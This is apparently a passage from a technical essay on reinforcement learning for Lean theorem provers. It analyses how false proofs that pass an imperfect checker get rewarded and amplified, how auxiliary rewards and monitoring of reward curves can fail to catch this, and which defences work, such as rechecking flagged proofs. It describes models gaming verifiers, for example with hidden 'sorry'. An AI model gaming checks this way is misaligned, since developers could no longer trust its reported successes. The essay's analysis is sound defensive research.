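A simpler safeguard is to keep the total auxiliary reward below the final reward. With R = A + λF, λ = 0.2 and F between 0 and 1, three outputs might earn the following:

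| Output | A | T | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real proof | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| False acceptance | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.18 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.20 |

If the check were perfect, the middle row could not occur. Every proof would earn at least 1 and every failed attempt at most 0.2, so partial progress alone could never earn more than a proof.

If the check is imperfect, the same cap means that every false acceptance scores at least 0.8 higher than every honest failure. In this example, the false acceptance also scores higher than the real proof. That is quite likely to happen if F rewards short proofs, because leaving out the hard part of a proof makes it shorter. If F counts closed subgoals, a tactic that closes a goal with a hidden `sorry` scores as well as one that proves it.

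Even an F that scores honest attempts well and false proofs badly cannot make a false acceptance earn less reward than an honest failure. The false acceptance receives the final reward of 1, so the honest failure's λF would have to be higher by more than 1 to make up for it. Since F is never more than 1, this would require λ to be greater than 1, which the cap rules out.

With λ = 2, for instance, an honest failure with F = 0.9 earns 1.8 and a false acceptance with F = 0.3 earns 1.6, which deters cheating. But a real proof with F = 0.3 also earns 1.6, so the model gets more reward for failing with a high F than for succeeding with a low one. The cap prevents this, which makes F safe under a perfect check, but it also makes F too weak to deter false acceptances under an imperfect one.

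Even when the check is perfect, the cap protects less than it appears to, because it ranks single outputs, while training compares policies by average reward. Suppose one policy takes a risky approach to a hard theorem and finds a real proof with F = 0.6 in 10% of its attempts. Its other attempts score nothing, so its average reward is 0.112. A policy that never proves the theorem but always reaches F = 1 averages 0.2, so training prefers it. The rate of real proofs then falls by 0.1, which is within the λ = 0.2 that the bound allows.

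### Paying only on acceptance

Developers can avoid that problem by giving the auxiliary reward only for accepted proofs. The model then gets nothing for partial progress, so it can't collect F instead of proving the theorem. However, F no longer helps on theorems where every attempt fails.

This suits *ProofOptimizer*, since the model starts from a working proof and only has to shorten it. For a valid proof no longer than the original, the reward is (|x| − |y|)/|x|, where |x| is the original length and |y| is the new length. With reinforcement learning, a single attempt shortened miniF2F proofs by an average of 63.6%, up from 45.1%.

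If the final check is imperfect, false proofs that pass it also receive this reward, and probably a larger one than real proofs do. Suppose the original proof has 300 tokens, seven valid attempts shorten it to 200, and an eighth attempt passes the check with a false proof of 15 tokens. The valid attempts get a reward of 0.33 each and the false one gets 0.95. Gu and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the false proof has an advantage of +0.54 and each valid one has −0.08. Without the false proof, the valid attempts would all have had an advantage of zero, so the model now learns to avoid valid shortenings as well as to repeat the false proof.

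Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened. Extreme shortening can be genuine, because Lean's automation sometimes proves in one step what a prover wrote out at length. Gu and colleagues found many miniF2F proofs of this kind and show a Putnam proof that went from 1,097 tokens to 76. A very short proof is therefore worth a closer look, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

They also found a milder problem that doesn't depend on the check. Some of the shortened proofs were valid but much slower, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force search. When they selected proofs by Lean's measure of computing effort instead of length, the slow ones disappeared. Rewarding only accepted proofs therefore doesn't fix any faults in F itself.

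Kim and Yun's tactic scores depend on acceptance in another way, because every tactic in a proof that passes scores 1. They sample four attempts per theorem, so when only one passes, it gets an outcome advantage of +1.73, and the first token of each of its tactics gets another +0.75. If that proof is a false acceptance, the line that caused the error also gets the extra credit, since a tactic score derived from the verdict repeats any mistake in it.

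### Fading and monitoring

Some developers would rather use F early in training and gradually reduce λ to zero, so that the model ends up training on the final check alone. This is a good plan if the check is perfect, since the λ in the bound disappears and only real success is rewarded. An imperfect check can also reward false proofs. In the worked example, the real proof and the false acceptance would both earn exactly 1, so the reward would not favour the real one.

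Another difficulty is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the weight λ whenever all attempts in a group get the same verdict. Suppose that all eight attempts pass, four of them real proofs with F = 0.6 and four false ones with F = 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are 1.12 and 1.18, and the advantages are −1 and +1. With λ = 0.002, the rewards are 1.0012 and 1.0018, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. A small λ therefore doesn't mean a small influence, unless λ is zero or tiny compared with the constant that many implementations add to the denominator. Without the division, as in *ProofOptimizer*, the advantages would shrink along with λ.

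Developers can also monitor both rewards and intervene if the auxiliary reward rises while acceptance doesn't. This is a sensible test for a model that has started to collect F instead of proving theorems, but it misses false acceptances that raise both rewards. If training raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 60% and the average F from 0.4 to 0.6, the test won't detect a problem even if every additional acceptance is false.

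The two curves may also rise together because of the scoring rule, since accepting more proofs automatically raises the tactic reward. Kim and Yun report that their tactic reward kept rising when they trained on outcome and tactic rewards together, and they take this as a sign that the two complement each other. Given the scoring rule, agreement between the curves would not be independent evidence that the proofs were real.

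### Why rare false acceptances spread on hard theorems

The size of the update depends on how many attempts in the group succeed. If a share p of the attempts passes and there is no auxiliary reward, GRPO gives each accepted attempt an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each rejected one −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight:

| Accepted attempts | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
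|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

On an easy theorem, a false acceptance might be grouped with six real proofs and one failure, and get an advantage of +0.38. On a theorem the model can't yet prove, the same exploit is the only success and gets +2.65, while the seven failed attempts get −0.38 each. The update therefore reinforces the exploit seven times as strongly on the harder theorem. The ratio is the same without dividing by the standard deviation, since the advantages are then 0.125 and 0.875.

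Suppose that the exploit works once in 1,000 attempts and that the theorems are too hard for the model to prove. Out of 10,000 groups of eight attempts, about 80 contain a false acceptance. In the other 9,920 or so, every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from the acceptance reward. On these theorems, the acceptance reward therefore trains the model only to cheat. False statements in the training set have this effect permanently, because they have no real proof.

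A capped auxiliary reward barely changes how strongly training reinforces the exploit. If the false acceptance earns 1.18 and all seven honest failures earn the maximum of 0.2, the false acceptance's advantage is still 2.65. If the failures have F values spread between 0.2 and 1, its advantage is about 2.62, and even the best failure gets −0.16. In the 9,920 groups without a success, the auxiliary reward can reinforce useful partial work, which may help the model find real proofs sooner. But those groups contain no false acceptances, so the model can't learn from them to avoid the exploit.

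### Corrupted rewards and hackable proxies

General theorems about imperfect rewards support parts of this analysis, though they apply to provers only under certain conditions. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied learners whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score, and lost every race. For a prover, we can treat each finished output as a state, with T as the true reward and A as the observed one. Every false acceptance is then a corrupt state.

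Everitt and colleagues' "No Free Lunch" theorem applies to a learner that has no information about how the observed reward relates to the true one. The learner's worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible policy, is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which good and bad states trade places but the observed rewards stay the same. The learner can't distinguish the two, so it acts identically in both and must do badly in one.

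Lean's users know far more than that about their checker, but this knowledge has to come from sources other than its verdicts. More training on A can't show which acceptances were false.

A further theorem assumes much more favourable conditions. The learner can reach any state and stay there, many states have a high true reward, and as few as two states may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct a family of such tasks in which the average regret still approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, the learner can lose 99.9% of the achievable reward. A checker with two bad outputs in 1,000 would look excellent on a random sample, but that is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward, because an optimizer doesn't choose its outputs at random.

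For a learner that maximizes observed reward, the theorem's proof assumes that a single state has the highest observed reward. Acceptance alone doesn't meet this assumption, because real proofs and falsely accepted ones both receive 1, and a model that happens to learn real proofs gains no reward by switching. An auxiliary reward can break the tie. In the worked example, the false acceptance receives 1.18 and the real proof 1.12, which brings the prover closer to the case the theorem describes.

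Everitt and colleagues also considered the milder assumption that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount. They rejected it because all of their examples violate it. Lean violates it too, because a false acceptance makes the reward wrong by a full point.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if changing the policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They proved that for finite tasks, over all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them is constant.

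A single false acceptance is enough to make acceptance hackable. A policy that triggers it in 60% of attempts and otherwise fails has a higher acceptance rate than a policy that produces a real proof in 50% of attempts, even though the first policy never produces a real proof. Considering only policies close to the best acceptance rate doesn't help, as Skalse and colleagues also prove in general. For example, a policy that always cheats is accepted every time, so it has a higher acceptance rate than a policy that finds a real proof 99% of the time.

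The same theorem explains why capping F preserves the ranking of outputs but not of policies. If policies were deterministic, a small enough F could never rank a failure above a success. When policies are random, one that is guaranteed a small reward can have a higher expected reward than one with a small chance of a large reward.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest ignoring cases in which the true loss is small. For a proof checker, the bound on real success limits that loss. If policy π is accepted more often than policy π′, choosing π lowers real success by at most ε(π) + δ(π′). If both rates are tiny for every policy that training might reach, acceptance is still hackable by the strict definition, but hacking it would lower real success very little.

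A later definition is closer to what a developer would care about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. The reference could be the prover before reinforcement learning. The change in real success is the change in acceptance, minus the change in ε, plus the change in δ. If acceptance rises from 40% to 70% while false acceptances (ε) rise from zero to 45% and δ stays at zero, real success falls from 40% to 25%.

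This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. A checker that is nearly always right about the original model's proofs easily meets that condition but can still be hackable.

### When the guarantees survive

Auxiliary rewards can still be useful, because a strict final check makes the usual arguments for them nearly true. For example, if the final policy has an ε of 0.1%, the truly best policy has a δ of 2%, and λ has faded to zero, the loss of real success is at most 2.1 percentage points. Potential-based shaping then preserves a nearly correct optimum, and giving reward only on acceptance rewards a false proof in at most one attempt in 1,000.

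However, a low average can hide a much higher rate of false acceptances on hard theorems. An ε of 0.1% over the training set could mean that false acceptances occur in 10% of attempts on the hardest 1% of theorems and nowhere else. If only 1% of the model's attempts on those theorems are honest proofs, about 10 in 11 of its successes there are false, and successes on those theorems get the largest advantages.

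An auxiliary signal can also help to find false acceptances if its errors are independent of the final check's. Everitt and colleagues explain why with what they call decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to compare with a corrupt state's high reward. The same problem arises when a submission tampers with the process checking it. If the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states, it can compare the reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can recover the true reward if one report comes from a source known to be safe, or if at most q sources are corrupt and more than 2q report on every state, so that a majority vote is always right.

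If at most one proof checker is ever wrong about the same proof, three checkers are enough for a majority vote. Developers who mainly want to avoid false acceptances need only two if both must accept, though a single faulty checker can then reject a valid proof. But it is hard to know how many checkers can be wrong about the same proof. The official kernel and nanoda, for example, both accepted the false proof based on unclear types. Adding checkers also doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong.

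Other kinds of signals could cover some of these cases, but their quality matters. Ulusan and colleagues tested whether language models can tell correct Lean proofs from incorrect ones, using 250 pairs. A model got credit only if it chose the correct proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%, and the best specialized prover scored 24.4%. Newer models may do better. The test is also limited evidence of how well these models would spot a false proof that Lean accepts, because Lean rejects the incorrect proofs in most of the pairs, and the rest use Python instead of Lean.

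A mediocre signal can still be useful if developers use it to decide which proofs to recheck instead of adding it to the reward. Suppose that 1,000 accepted proofs include ten false ones, and that a signal flags 80% of the false proofs and 5% of the real ones. It flags about 58 proofs, and running a strict check on each, at 20 seconds per proof, takes about 20 minutes of computing. If the strict checker is right about all of them and the harness withholds the whole reward from those that fail, eight of the ten false proofs earn nothing. If developers had instead added the signal to the reward as F, with a weight of 0.2, all ten would still have earned at least 1.

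The two false proofs that the signal does not flag keep their reward, so training will reinforce whatever made them hard to flag. Developers therefore also need to recheck a random sample of unflagged proofs.
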